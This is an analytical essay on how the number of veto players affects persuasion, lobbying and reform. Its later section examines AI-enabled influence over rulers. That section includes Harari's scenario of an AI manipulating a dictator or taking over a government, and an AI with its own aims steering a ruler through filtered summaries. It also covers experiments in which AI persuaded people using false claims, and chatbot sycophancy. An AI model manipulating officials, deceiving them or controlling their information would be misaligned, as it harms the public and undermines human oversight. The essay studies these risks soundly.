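This is evidence against the idea that lone rulers are better at market reform, but it is less informative about whether they change policy more often, because the index measures how far a country has moved towards free markets. A ruler who privatised an industry and later renationalised it would have made two large changes and ended up with the same score. If some personalist rulers liberalised quickly and others did the reverse, their changes would also cancel out in the average. Growth rates varied much more from case to case in autocracies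 than in democracies, as one would expect if much depends on what a particular ruler wants.

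## What it takes to win over one decision-maker or several

Anyone who wants to change a policy has to persuade every opponent who can block the change. In a simple illustration, not meant as an estimate for any real government, each of *k* such opponents is persuaded with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of persuading all of them is then *pᵏ*, which falls as *k* grows.

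| Chance of persuading each opponent | One opponent | Two opponents | Five opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 33% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

Someone who must persuade all five decision-makers will almost always fail if the chance of persuading each one is 50%, but having to persuade five instead of one makes little difference if that chance is 99%.

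Someone who wants to stop a change needs to persuade only one veto player to refuse it. If five veto players all support the change, and the persuader has a 20 per cent chance of turning each of them against it, the chance of turning at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if a single ruler decides.

The time needed to win over several people depends on whether the persuader can talk to them simultaneously. Suppose each opponent takes a month to win over on average, and the chance of success in the next week is the same however long the persuader has been trying. Winning over five opponents one after another takes five months on average. If the persuader works on all five at once, the first agrees after a fifth of a month on average, the second after another quarter, and so on, for a total of 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1, or about 2.3 months. A persuader with a large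 staff, or with an AI system that can hold many conversations at once, would need little more than twice as long for five people as for one. In practice, some people never agree, and the first to agree may change their minds before the last is won over.

The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that people decide independently. Officials may read the same briefing, trust the same adviser or consult the same AI system. If all five opponents follow one adviser, and a persuader has an 80 per cent chance of convincing that adviser, the chance of winning all five is also 80 per cent, not 33 per cent. If all five follow the adviser half the time and otherwise decide independently, the chance is about 56 per cent. A shared adviser helps a weak persuader proportionally more. With a 10 per cent chance per person, five independent opponents all agree once in 100,000 attempts, while five who follow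 the same adviser agree once in ten.

The same dependence makes a change harder to block. A persuader with a 67 per cent chance of turning at least one of five independent supporters has only a 20 per cent chance if all five listen to one adviser. In both cases, five people with a shared adviser act as one veto player, even if the constitution requires all five to sign.

### When one person's approval convinces the others

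People also influence each other. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) models a sponsor who wants a group to approve a project. The members don't know whether the project would help or hurt them. The sponsor can give any of them a report that would settle the question, but reading it takes effort.

Suppose that each member would gain 1 from a good project and lose 1 from a bad one, and that reading the report takes effort worth 0.2. If she can't read the report, a member would approve the project when she thinks it has a better than 50 per cent chance of being good for her. If she can read it, she would do so when that chance is between 20 and 80 per cent. Below 20 per cent she would reject the project unread, and above 80 per cent she would approve it unread. With a gain of *G*, a loss of *L* and reading effort worth *c*, the thresholds of 50, 20 and 80 per cent become *L*/(*G*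 + *L*), *c*/*G* and 1 − *c*/*L*.

A sponsor might need five ministers to all approve a project. They put the chance that it is good for them at 90, 70, 60, 55 and 36 per cent, and anything that is good for a more doubtful minister is also good for the less doubtful ones. Only the minister at 36 per cent is opposed, but the sponsor does best to give the report to the one at 70 per cent. If she reads it and approves the project, the opponent can infer that the chance it is good for him has risen to 0.36/0.7, or 51 per cent, so he approves it without reading the report. The sponsor succeeds 70 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent if the report goes to the opponent himself.

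Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. The minister at 90 per cent can't start one, because everyone knows she would approve without reading the report. The others therefore learn nothing about the project from her support.

A cascade also needs members whose interests overlap. If one minister's benefit from the project is unrelated to another's, the sponsor has to convince each opponent separately, and the chance of approval can be even lower than *pᵏ*. Suppose two opponents each have an independent 40 per cent chance of benefiting, so that both benefit 16 per cent of the time. If the first one asked knows she is first, she won't read the report, because a 16 per cent chance of a gain of 1 isn't worth an effort of 0.2. A lone ruler with a 40 per cent chance of benefiting would read it and approve 40 per cent of the time.

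An extra veto player can sometimes help the sponsor. A lone ruler who sees an 18 per cent chance of benefiting from the project would not read the report, so the project cannot pass. If a second person who sees a 30 per cent chance must also agree, and their interests overlap as the ministers' do, that person will read it. Their approval would raise the ruler's estimate to 60 per cent, enough for the ruler to agree as well, so the project passes 30 per cent of the time.

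*Consensus Building* extends this to people picked at random. If half of the possible decision-makers are willing to read the report, and each of these has a 30 per cent chance of liking what it says, a lone decision-maker approves 15 per cent of the time. A pair approves 22.5 per cent of the time, as long as one member's informed approval is enough for the other. The pair is more likely to approve only in a population of sceptics. Four of the five ministers would have approved the project unread if they had ruled alone, so the sponsor would on average have done better with a lone ruler.

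The sponsor may also gain by hiding who has already agreed. Conference organisers do something similar when they tell each of two well-known speakers that the other will probably come. In the model, hiding this information can win over two people who would each have refused to read the report alone, provided their interests overlap strongly. Some versions of the trick fail if the members talk to each other, because they may discover that nobody has read anything.

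The most useful person to persuade may have no veto. Awad and Minaudier (2025), in *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections*, studied an interest group that can brief one policymaker privately before a majority vote. That policymaker has to be open to persuasion and able to persuade the others. Access becomes more valuable as the policymaker's views get closer to the group's, until they are so close that colleagues stop trusting the endorsement and access is worth nothing. The exception is the agenda setter, who may be worth lobbying even when far from the group's views, because there is no vote without a proposal.

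### When the persuader chooses the evidence

In Bardhi and Guo's (2018) model in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, adding another person who must agree never helps the persuader, which is the opposite of what Caillaud and Tirole found. Bardhi and Guo assume that evidence takes no effort to read and that the persuader can choose how accurate it is, whereas Caillaud and Tirole's sponsor could only show the whole report or withhold it.

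Suppose 30 out of 100 projects are good for a decision-maker, who would gain as much from a good project as she would lose from a bad one. Without more evidence, she rejects them all. The persuader designs a test that passes all 30 good projects and 30 of the 70 bad ones. The decision-maker knows how the test works, but a project that passes has an even chance of being good, which is just enough for her to approve it. She approves 60 projects, twice as many as are good for her. If she would lose twice as much from a bad project as she would gain from a good one, the test can pass only 15 bad projects, and she approves 45 in total.

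How often a persuader wins over five decision-makers depends on how closely their interests match. If every project is either good for all five or bad for all five, the persuader only has to convince the most demanding one, and succeeds as often as if that person decided alone. If their interests are independent and each sees evidence only about their own, the persuader has to win each approval separately. If each approves 60 per cent of the time, all five approve about 8 per cent of the time.

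In intermediate cases, the persuader may tell the most demanding person exactly whether a project benefits her. This makes her harder to win over, but the others know that she approves only what is good for her, so they need less evidence of their own. In one of Bardhi and Guo's examples, with three voters, the strictest gets fully accurate evidence, while the other two get evidence that leads them to approve many bad projects. A demanding veto player can thus improve the information behind a decision even if the persuader controls all of it.

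When approval must be unanimous, the persuader in this model does equally well by approaching people together or one at a time, in any order. But if even one person can be outvoted, a persuader who can send each member a private message, based on evidence about everyone's interests, can get almost any project approved. Suppose four votes out of five are enough. The persuader nearly always advises all five members to approve, whether the project is good or bad. Occasionally the persuader advises only four to approve, mostly when the project is good for those four. A member's vote changes the outcome only in these rare cases, so each member who is advised to approve reasons that, if her vote is decisive, the project is probably good for her.

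Few real officials reason like this, and the result depends on the model's details. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, found that a persuader did no better with private signals than with public ones. Still, the difference between requiring all five votes and requiring four of five may be much larger than it looks, because nobody has a veto when four votes are enough.

### Paying for votes

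Persuaders can also offer money, favours or changes to the proposal. How much they must offer depends on whether anyone is making competing offers. If nobody is, people who hardly care about a policy may accept very little, and winning over five of them may take little more than winning over one.

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) studies two buyers competing for votes. The first buyer makes payments, and the second then has a last chance to win votes back. Suppose the decision-makers don't care about the policy itself, and the second buyer will spend up to $1 million to defeat it. If the first buyer needs three votes out of five and pays only three people, the second has to win back just one of them, so the first must pay each of the three $1 million. Paying all five is cheaper, because the second buyer then has to win back three, and paying each person a third of a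 million dollars is enough to prevent that.

| Votes needed | First buyer's cheapest plan | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A lone ruler | $1 million to the ruler | $1 million |
| 3 of 5 | $333,000 to each of the five | $1.67 million |
| 4 of 5 | $500,000 to each of the five | $2.5 million |
| 5 of 5 | $1 million to each of the five | $5 million |

When vote-buyers compete, winning over five veto players costs five times as much as winning over one, while winning a majority vote among five people costs less than twice as much. A buyer who wants to protect the status quo needs to win over only one veto player, so competition favours the status quo more as the number of veto players grows.

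Most decision-makers do care about policy. Snyder (1991) found in *On Buying Legislatures* that a lobbyist who can pay legislators different amounts should pay most to those who are slightly opposed, because supporters will vote for the change anyway and strong opponents cost too much. But the lobbyist can ignore strong opponents only if they can be outvoted. If they have a veto, the lobbyist must pay even the most hostile one, who may demand more than the change is worth to the lobbyist.

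Daniel Diermeier and Roger Myerson applied a vote-buying model to legislatures with several chambers in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures* (1999). In the example above, adding a second chamber of five that also votes by majority doubles the first buyer's cost to $3.33 million, because the rival can defeat the bill in either chamber. A president with a veto adds another $1 million.

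Diermeier and Myerson argue that the chambers will respond by changing their own rules. A chamber that raises its requirement from three votes to four can collect $2.5 million instead of $1.67 million, as long as the buyer doesn't give up. This raises the buyer's total cost by half if there is only one chamber but by only a quarter if there are two, so the buyer is less likely to walk away when there are two. Legislatures that share power with another chamber or a president therefore have a reason to create more internal vetoes, such as powerful committees or supermajority rules, while a legislature that decides alone has more reason to hand power to a single leader. The model makes the large simplification that legislators want only to maximise payments, but it shows why vetoes may multiply where there are already several.

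### Compensation and better proposals

Governments also pay for agreement openly, as India did when it promised its states compensation for lost tax revenue. *How Reform Happens* (Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer, 2026) models such payments. In the model, a reform must pass *k* veto points. If it passes each with probability *p*, it passes them all with probability *pᵏ*. The reformer can raise *p* by compensating more of the people who would lose.

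Suppose each veto point stops a reform half the time if no losers are compensated, and never if all of them are. Compensation wastes some of the reform's benefit, for instance through administrative costs. The reformer chooses how many losers to compensate by weighing that waste against the better chance of success.

| Waste from compensating all losers | One veto point | Two veto points |
|---|---|---|
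| A quarter of the reform's net benefit | Compensates 87% of losers, passes 93% of the time | Compensates all losers, always passes |
| All of the reform's net benefit | Compensates 33% of losers, passes 67% of the time | Compensates 50% of losers, passes 56% of the time |

When compensation is cheap, a second veto point makes the reform more likely to pass, because the reformer compensates everyone rather than risk a veto. When compensation is expensive, a second veto point makes the reform less likely to pass, though the drop is smaller than it would be if the reformer offered no extra compensation.

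Djankov and colleagues compared this model with 3,590 attempts at regulatory reform in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. In rich countries, 95 per cent of technological reforms, such as online tax returns, succeeded, compared with 80 per cent of reforms that needed a new law. That fits the idea that more vetoes mean more failures, but putting a form online is also less controversial than changing labour law. The success rates probably overstate the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because Djankov and colleagues count a reform that fails twice and then passes as one success.

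The number of vetoes explained only part of the pattern. In poor countries the executive stopped 25 per cent of technological reforms, compared with 3 per cent in rich countries, although these reforms seldom need anyone else's consent. Richer countries also attempted more reforms and completed a larger share of them. The researchers suggest that richer countries may be better at compensating those who lose from reform, but they can't separate this from other factors that make reform easier.

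Another way to win over a veto player is to write a better proposal. *Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2023) models rival groups that spend money to improve their proposals in ways everyone values whatever their politics, such as cutting costs. A group that dislikes the status quo has to put more work into its proposal if a veto player is defending the status quo. A centrist decision-maker can therefore be better off with fairly extreme veto players than with a free choice among poorer proposals. If the veto players are very extreme, the groups can't afford an improvement that would satisfy them, so they stop trying and policy doesn't change. The paper uses the model to explain how the US Senate has changed since the 1970s. At first its veto players were fairly moderate, and both sides developed proposals. As the parties grew apart, the majority developed policies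 while the minority obstructed them, and the Senate is now gridlocked.

### How vetoes can weaken special interests

People who want to buy a policy are often trying to block a better one. After communism collapsed, some businesses profited from half-finished reforms and wanted them to stay unfinished. *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky 2010) uses a formal model to show that more veto players can help reform by weakening such groups.

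As a simplified example, suppose that oil traders can earn $3 million a year if the government lets them export freely but keeps domestic prices low. Every decision-maker wants to replace the old system and prefers a full reform, but would accept this partial one for $1 million. The traders can pay a lone president, but they can't afford the $5 million needed to win over five veto players, who therefore reject the partial reform and agree on the full one. In Gehlbach and Malesky's model, several veto players also make reversals less likely, so the same institutions can help a reform pass and then protect it.

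An earlier draft, *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* (2007), gives a different explanation, based on who makes the proposal. If the state pays 10 per cent of childcare costs, a lone ruler who wants 50 will raise the share to 50. If a second veto player who wants 70 joins the government and becomes the agenda setter, it will propose 70, and the first will accept because 70 is closer to 50 than 10 is. Policy then moves 60 points instead of 40. This doesn't contradict Tsebelis, because the second player has not added to the set of policies that could pass. Adding a player has this effect only if both want to move policy in the same direction and the new player wants to go further.

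In their draft, Gehlbach and Malesky tested this on 24 post-communist countries, with 282 yearly observations. They measured veto players with Henisz's index and reform with scores from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which they converted to a scale from 0, an unreformed socialist economy, to 100. Near the bottom of the scale, countries with more veto players changed faster. An increase of one standard deviation in Henisz's index went with about two extra points of change a year, compared with an average of 3.8. The effect shrank as reform progressed and turned negative at a score between about 43 and 51.

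The turning point also depended on the type of reform. The effect of veto players stayed positive until a score of about 72 for opening up trade and 83 for selling small businesses. It turned negative at about 40 for restructuring state companies and 44 for reforming banks. Most governments agreed on private shops and freer trade, but the harder reforms threatened workers, managers and people who had profited from the easy ones.

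These results are strong evidence against the idea that adding veto players always slows change. They are weaker evidence for either explanation, since both predict faster early reform with more veto players. The researchers controlled for wealth, democracy and distance from Western Europe, but the countries that spread power more widely may have wanted reform more strongly, for reasons these measures miss. The researchers also counted change in either direction, so a country that reversed a reform would appear to move as fast as one that extended it.

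Banking crises offer a more direct test, because governments have to decide how much public money to give to a small and well-organised industry. *Banking Crises and the Effect of Political Checks and Balances on Special Interest Influence* (Keefer 2001) found that governments with more veto players transferred less money to the financial sector and were less likely to let insolvent banks keep operating. The effect was smaller when more money was at stake. This might be because a larger gain can cover payments to more veto players. If the oil traders stood to gain $10 million instead of $3 million, they could pay all five veto players and still make a profit.

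In an earlier draft, *When Do Special Interests Run Rampant*, Keefer also found smaller transfers when elections were near and when voters were better informed. Vetoes are thus only one of several things that protect a government from lobbying. A smaller transfer isn't always better policy, since a government that hesitates to support its banks in a panic may make the crisis worse.

### Evidence from aid and from Brazilian mayors

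In *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2007), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argued that donors give aid in return for policy concessions, and that these are cheaper to buy from a leader with a small "winning coalition", the group of supporters a leader has to keep happy. Using data from the US Agency for International Development for the years after the Second World War, they found that countries with small coalitions were more likely to receive aid, but that among recipients, those with larger coalitions got more. This fits the argument that concessions cost more where the coalition is larger.

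However, the records show only the payments, not what the donors got for them. Poor countries also tend to have small coalitions, and coalition size is hard to separate from other features of autocracy. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker studied a clearer case in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006). Ten of the Council's seats rotate among countries, and American aid to a country rose by an average of 59 per cent while it held one. The United States was evidently willing to pay more when a government's vote was more useful, although this doesn't prove that the money changed any votes.

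In 2003 the United States wanted to invade Iraq partly from Turkey, and offered Turkey about $6 billion in grants and much more in loans. The Turkish government agreed to put the request to parliament. On 1 March, 264 members voted for it and 250 against, but it failed because 19 abstained, leaving it three votes short of a majority of those present. American negotiators had persuaded the government but not enough of the ruling party's legislators.

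Egypt's president Anwar Sadat had far more freedom when he made peace with Israel in 1979. Egypt then became one of the largest recipients of American aid. Sadat was assassinated in 1981, but his successors kept the treaty. A policy that depends on one person's agreement can outlast that person if the next ruler has the same reasons to keep it, and in Egypt one of those reasons was continuing aid.

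Information can change policy without any payment to decision-makers. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini tested this in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). In one experiment, they offered mayors the results of studies of public programmes. The mayors were willing to pay for the results and changed their beliefs after seeing them. They valued large studies more than small ones but on average did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

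In another experiment, the researchers told a random group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This raised the probability that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points. The random selection makes this difference much better evidence of influence than a correlation between lobbying and policy.

The researchers had chosen an easy case. The letters were cheap, the evidence was good, and few mayors had any reason to object. Even so, the information led only about one municipality in ten to act differently. Mayors could also send the letters without a new law from the council, so the experiment measured how often information persuades one decision-maker, not how much harder it would have been to persuade several.

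## Personalist autocracies and democracies as targets for AI-enabled influence

In *Nexus* (2024), Yuval Noah Harari imagines a security algorithm warning a dictator that his defence minister is about to have him killed and asking permission to kill the minister first. The dictator may die if he ignores a true warning, but he becomes the algorithm's puppet if he acts on a false one. Harari thinks dictators are probably "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield" (quoted in SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus*).

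Yuval Noah Harari compared dictators with democratic leaders in a SpotMedia interview, *AI is not all good news for dictators*. An AI that had learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press, large companies and campaign groups. To take over an authoritarian system, it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". Harari also sees an advantage for dictators, because AI could process far more information at the centre than Soviet officials could. But subordinates have overthrown or controlled many autocrats, and he thinks a powerful AI could do the same.

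Harari is describing an AI system that takes over a government. A lobbyist or foreign power that uses AI to change one policy needs to achieve much less, but the argument rests on the same assumptions. The persuader has to reach the ruler, the ruler has to believe what he hears, and officials have to carry out his orders. The policy then has to last when someone else tries to change the ruler's mind.

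### Reaching the ruler

Vladimir Putin said in 2018 that he did not own a smartphone. Anyone who wanted to show him an argument written by AI would have needed an aide, a minister or a friend to bring it to him. These people can hold back anything that threatens their own position, so each of them may be able to stop an argument from reaching him, even without any say over policy.

Limited access to a lone ruler can cancel the advantage of having only one person to convince. Suppose a persuader convinces half of the people they reach. In a democracy, either of two opponents can block the change, and the persuader can reach each of them 80 per cent of the time. The chance of winning both is 0.4², or 16 per cent. A lone ruler would be harder to win over if the persuader could reach him less than 32 per cent of the time. With five opponents, the chance of success in the democracy falls to about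 1 per cent, and the persuader could match it by reaching the ruler about 2 per cent of the time.

Access to the ruler is much less of a problem for a company that supplies his AI system, or for the system itself if it has its own aims. They may never need to talk to him, because they can influence him through the system's summaries, which his aides print out.

The United Arab Emirates named a National Artificial Intelligence System as an advisory member of the cabinet and of all federal boards from January 2026, according to the Government of Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE Government*. The cabinet later added 32 specialised AI advisers to analyse policies and laws, assess their effects and make recommendations, according to the same office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. Ministers can ignore their advice. The country is also an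 imperfect example of one-man rule, because its constitution requires five of the seven hereditary rulers, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, to agree on major federal decisions.

Democratic leaders use chatbots too. Ulf Kristersson said in 2025, as Sweden's prime minister, that he often asked them for a second opinion. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* gives several other examples. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, tried an AI tool on a pension bill and was astonished by its suggestions, which included specific wording. His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

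The consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in the United States. Of these, 27 per cent said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025 (Hawkins, 2026, *AI use surges among policymakers*). The survey relied on self-reports, so it can't show how many decisions AI changed.

Most known examples come from democracies, partly because journalists there can question ministers and request official records. No one can request such records from the Kremlin, so the examples are poor evidence that autocrats use chatbots less than democratic leaders do.

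### Experiments on AI persuasion

In another discussion of algorithmic takeovers, Harari said the only thing missing was enough trust in the algorithm among people higher up. There is now good evidence on how well AI persuades ordinary people in conversation.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group discussed a non-political topic.

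| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader did better than the AI's average.

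AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

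These results suggest that an AI's influence on a ruler depends partly on how the ruler receives advice. A chatbot can make many arguments to a ruler who spends an hour a day with it, but it loses most of that advantage if the ruler reads only a single page from an aide. Even then, the AI may be as persuasive as some of the best human debaters.

An earlier experiment on 5,267 people, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found that a chatbot was no more persuasive than campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. Both findings may be right, because this study compared the chatbot with professional videos and the other used people typing replies. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters by about 4 points out of 100, while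 similar conversations moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about 10. A ruler's firmest commitments may likewise be harder to shift than his views on a technical question.

AI can also change what people do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to professional canvassers. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on people's attitudes did not predict its effects on their actions, so a ruler who comes to like a policy may still not adopt it.

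None of these experiments tested anyone who could change a law. The participants had agreed to take part, but a persuader may never get to talk to a ruler. They had little to lose from a wrong answer, while a ruler could lose office or his life. Many people also compete to influence a ruler, whereas no adviser interrupted the participants to say that the AI was mistaken. The experiments measured averages over thousands of people, but a personalist autocracy's policy depends on one person who may be very unlike the average. The results therefore cannot show how likely an AI is to persuade a dictator, or whether a dictator is easier to persuade than a president.

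The closest evidence on officials comes from the Brazilian mayors and their reminder letters, but that experiment did not use AI.

### What a frightened ruler believes

Dictators have particular reasons to distrust advisers. In the model presented in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, repression gives a dictator more to fear from losing power, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence and makes more mistakes. An AI adviser has no relatives or career that he can threaten, so he may doubt that he can control it. But he may also be reassured that it cannot seize power for itself, as a general could.

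A ruler who fears a plot may act even on a warning that is probably false. Suppose one of his 100 senior officials is plotting against him, and an algorithm classifies 95 per cent of plotters and 95 per cent of loyal officials correctly. On average it will flag about six people, of whom about one is a plotter, so each warning has a 16 per cent chance of being true. If the ruler thinks missing a plot is ten times as bad as dismissing a loyal official, he should act on any warning with more than a one in eleven chance of being true. He would therefore dismiss all six, and anyone who could add a name to the algorithm's list could get an official removed.

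This is the best argument for Harari's word "paranoid", but it applies mainly to threats. Acting on doubtful advice about a tax or a pension age doesn't protect a ruler in the same way. An AI might therefore find it easier to turn him against his officials than to persuade him to adopt a particular policy. Removing officials could still change policy later, especially if they had opposed the change.

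*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the same problem in mass surveillance. If a system is 99 per cent accurate and scans a million people for ten real threats, it will flag about 10,000 innocent people. Better technology can reduce such errors, but citizens learn to avoid the words or habits the system looks for.

### Confusing a dictator without controlling him

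In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI can lead dictators to make worse decisions even when no one is trying to manipulate them. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* gives their view that AI can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". They were replying to Harari's earlier argument that AI might turn the concentration of information from a handicap for dictatorships into an advantage.

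Farrell (2023) argues in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that officials falsify figures that affect their careers, and that a system trained on those figures repeats the errors. The errors can grow because few critics in an autocracy are free to point them out. Farrell admits that the 2022 essay offered plausible claims more than tested ones, but he cites research by Eddie Yang as support.

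Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and scored them with a real company's model for detecting politically sensitive content. The model's training data came from people who already censored themselves, so it was poor at recognising what they might say in a crisis. Adding more censored posts hardly helped, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved the model significantly.

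Yang was testing a tool for censors, and today's chatbots have learned from far more varied text. A chatbot may give a dictator facts about the outside world that his ministers are afraid to mention. It is less likely to show him how angry people are in a distant province, because that information still has to come from frightened citizens and officials. Egorov and Sonin (2026) model AI advice in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* and find that better-informed people receive more informative and less politically slanted advice. If that holds for rulers, those whose officials withhold information would also get worse advice from AI.

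Farrell and colleagues' argument implies that a confused ruler will make more mistakes, but those mistakes need not serve any particular persuader. The argument counts against the idea that autocracies will use AI well, and much less against Harari's claim that they are vulnerable to it. A ruler who cannot check what he hears may be more likely both to make his own mistakes and to accept somebody else's lies.

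### Whether officials obey

A persuaded ruler still depends on others to carry out his orders. In March 1945 Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's factories and transport system. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked with officials and industrialists to prevent much of it. They expected the regime to fall within weeks, so disobedience was less risky than it would have been a few years earlier.

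Officials can also use a ruler's policy for their own purposes. During the pandemic, China's national policy was to contain the virus, and health codes turned red to stop people who might spread it from travelling. In Henan province in 2022, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials reportedly turned the codes red for bank customers planning to protest about their frozen savings.

AI could make a ruler's orders easier to carry out by replacing some of the people who might refuse or distort them. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the UAE aims to use agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, across half of government sectors and operations within two years. The government has also approved an AI system intended to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent. Faster drafting and fewer officials would shorten the time between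 a ruler's decision and its effects, whether the decision is good or bad.

### Keeping rival persuaders away

Getting a policy adopted is of limited use if someone else can get it reversed the next month. Suppose a persuader has a 20 per cent chance each month of convincing a personalist ruler to adopt a policy, and a rival then has the same monthly chance of convincing him to drop it. Suppose both chances are 2 per cent in a democracy with several veto players.

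| | Lone ruler | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait before adoption | 5 months | 50 months |
| Average time before reversal | 5 months | 50 months |
| Share of the first year with the policy in force | 44% | 11% |
| Share of the first ten years with the policy in force | 49% | 40% |

In the long run the policy is in force half the time in both countries. The lone ruler is a much better target for someone who needs results soon, or who wants something irreversible, such as a war. For someone who wants a tax to stay in place for ten years, the advantage is much smaller. In practice the chances of adoption and reversal are rarely equal, and a policy may create supporters who then defend it.

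The policy would also be in force for more of the time if the persuader could keep rivals away from the ruler. If a rival's monthly chance of success fell from 20 to 2 per cent, the policy would be in force 91 per cent of the time in the long run. In *Nexus*, Harari gives the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and relied on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, for news from Rome. Sejanus gained great power by controlling what reached the emperor. According to the historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia sent him a letter through a trusted slave, warning of a plot. Tiberius turned against Sejanus, who was dead before the end of the year 31.

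One letter was enough to bring down Sejanus because he controlled most, but not all, of the emperor's information. A ruler who lets one AI system filter his messages, summarise his reports and check his advisers' claims would be in a position similar to the emperor's. Influence over him would be harder to keep if he used several systems from rival suppliers and still talked to people who dislike each other.

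The effects of a single conversation also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. An outsider who gets one meeting with a ruler may therefore have little lasting effect, while a chatbot the ruler consults every day can repeat and adapt its arguments. Researchers have not yet shown whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

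China's pandemic policy shows how quickly even a major commitment can end. The government enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. Protests spread across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing announced the most sweeping relaxation since the pandemic began. It did not need a legislative vote to end the policy. But the protests and a weakening economy came before the reversal, so the case is better evidence that an autocracy can change course quickly than that an adviser can persuade it to.

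### Where democracies are exposed

Harari's list of people who could oppose a manipulated president is less reassuring when the president can act alone. AlgorithmWatch reports that several observers worked out a formula that matched the American tariffs of April 2025, and that people who asked several chatbots how to fix trade deficits got the same formula, along with warnings that it was simplistic and risky. AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that nobody can prove the administration got the formula from a chatbot. If it did, the chatbot's advice changed policy without the agreement of any member of Congress.

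Someone who wants a law passed could use AI to prepare a different argument for each of the 535 members of Congress and reply to all of them within seconds. Members may still refuse to read the messages, and a rival can use the same technology. The advantage would go mainly to whoever had better systems or access.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could gain power even if everyone had equal access, because they can choose which positions their models promote. This matters in governments that rely on a few companies. More than 6,000 British officials used Redbox, a chatbot built for the civil service, in the summer of 2025. By October the government was closing it as departments moved to commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot. If many veto players consult the same product, an error or hidden bias could affect them all at once. AlgorithmWatch warns that officials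 may also mistake similar answers from one chatbot for independent agreement.

A shared chatbot won't necessarily give everyone the same answer. AlgorithmWatch asked models which policy the evidence supported most strongly and told them the answer was for a particular politician. In one test, replacing a centre-left German politician's name with a centre-right one's reversed the answer. Such reversals did not happen in every test, but this one is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to adjust its answers to suit the user.

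The two tendencies would have opposite effects on policy change. Suppose the three parties in the childcare example, which want the state to pay 30, 50 and 70 per cent, all consult the same chatbot. If it moves the outer parties halfway towards 50, the core shrinks from 30–70 to 40–60. The parties could not have agreed to change a status quo of 65 before, but they can now lower it to any level above 55. If the chatbot instead flatters the outer parties until they want 20 and 80, the core grows and change becomes harder.

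*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives some reason to expect convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people AI advice in 30 kinds of decision, and on average the advice moved them away from their initial leanings, although most of the experts surveyed had predicted the opposite. The effect was weaker when the AI was made more sycophantic. Politicians may respond differently because they have voters and parties to please, but the experiment suggests that widespread AI advice could make some coalitions quicker to agree even if nobody is trying to manipulate them.

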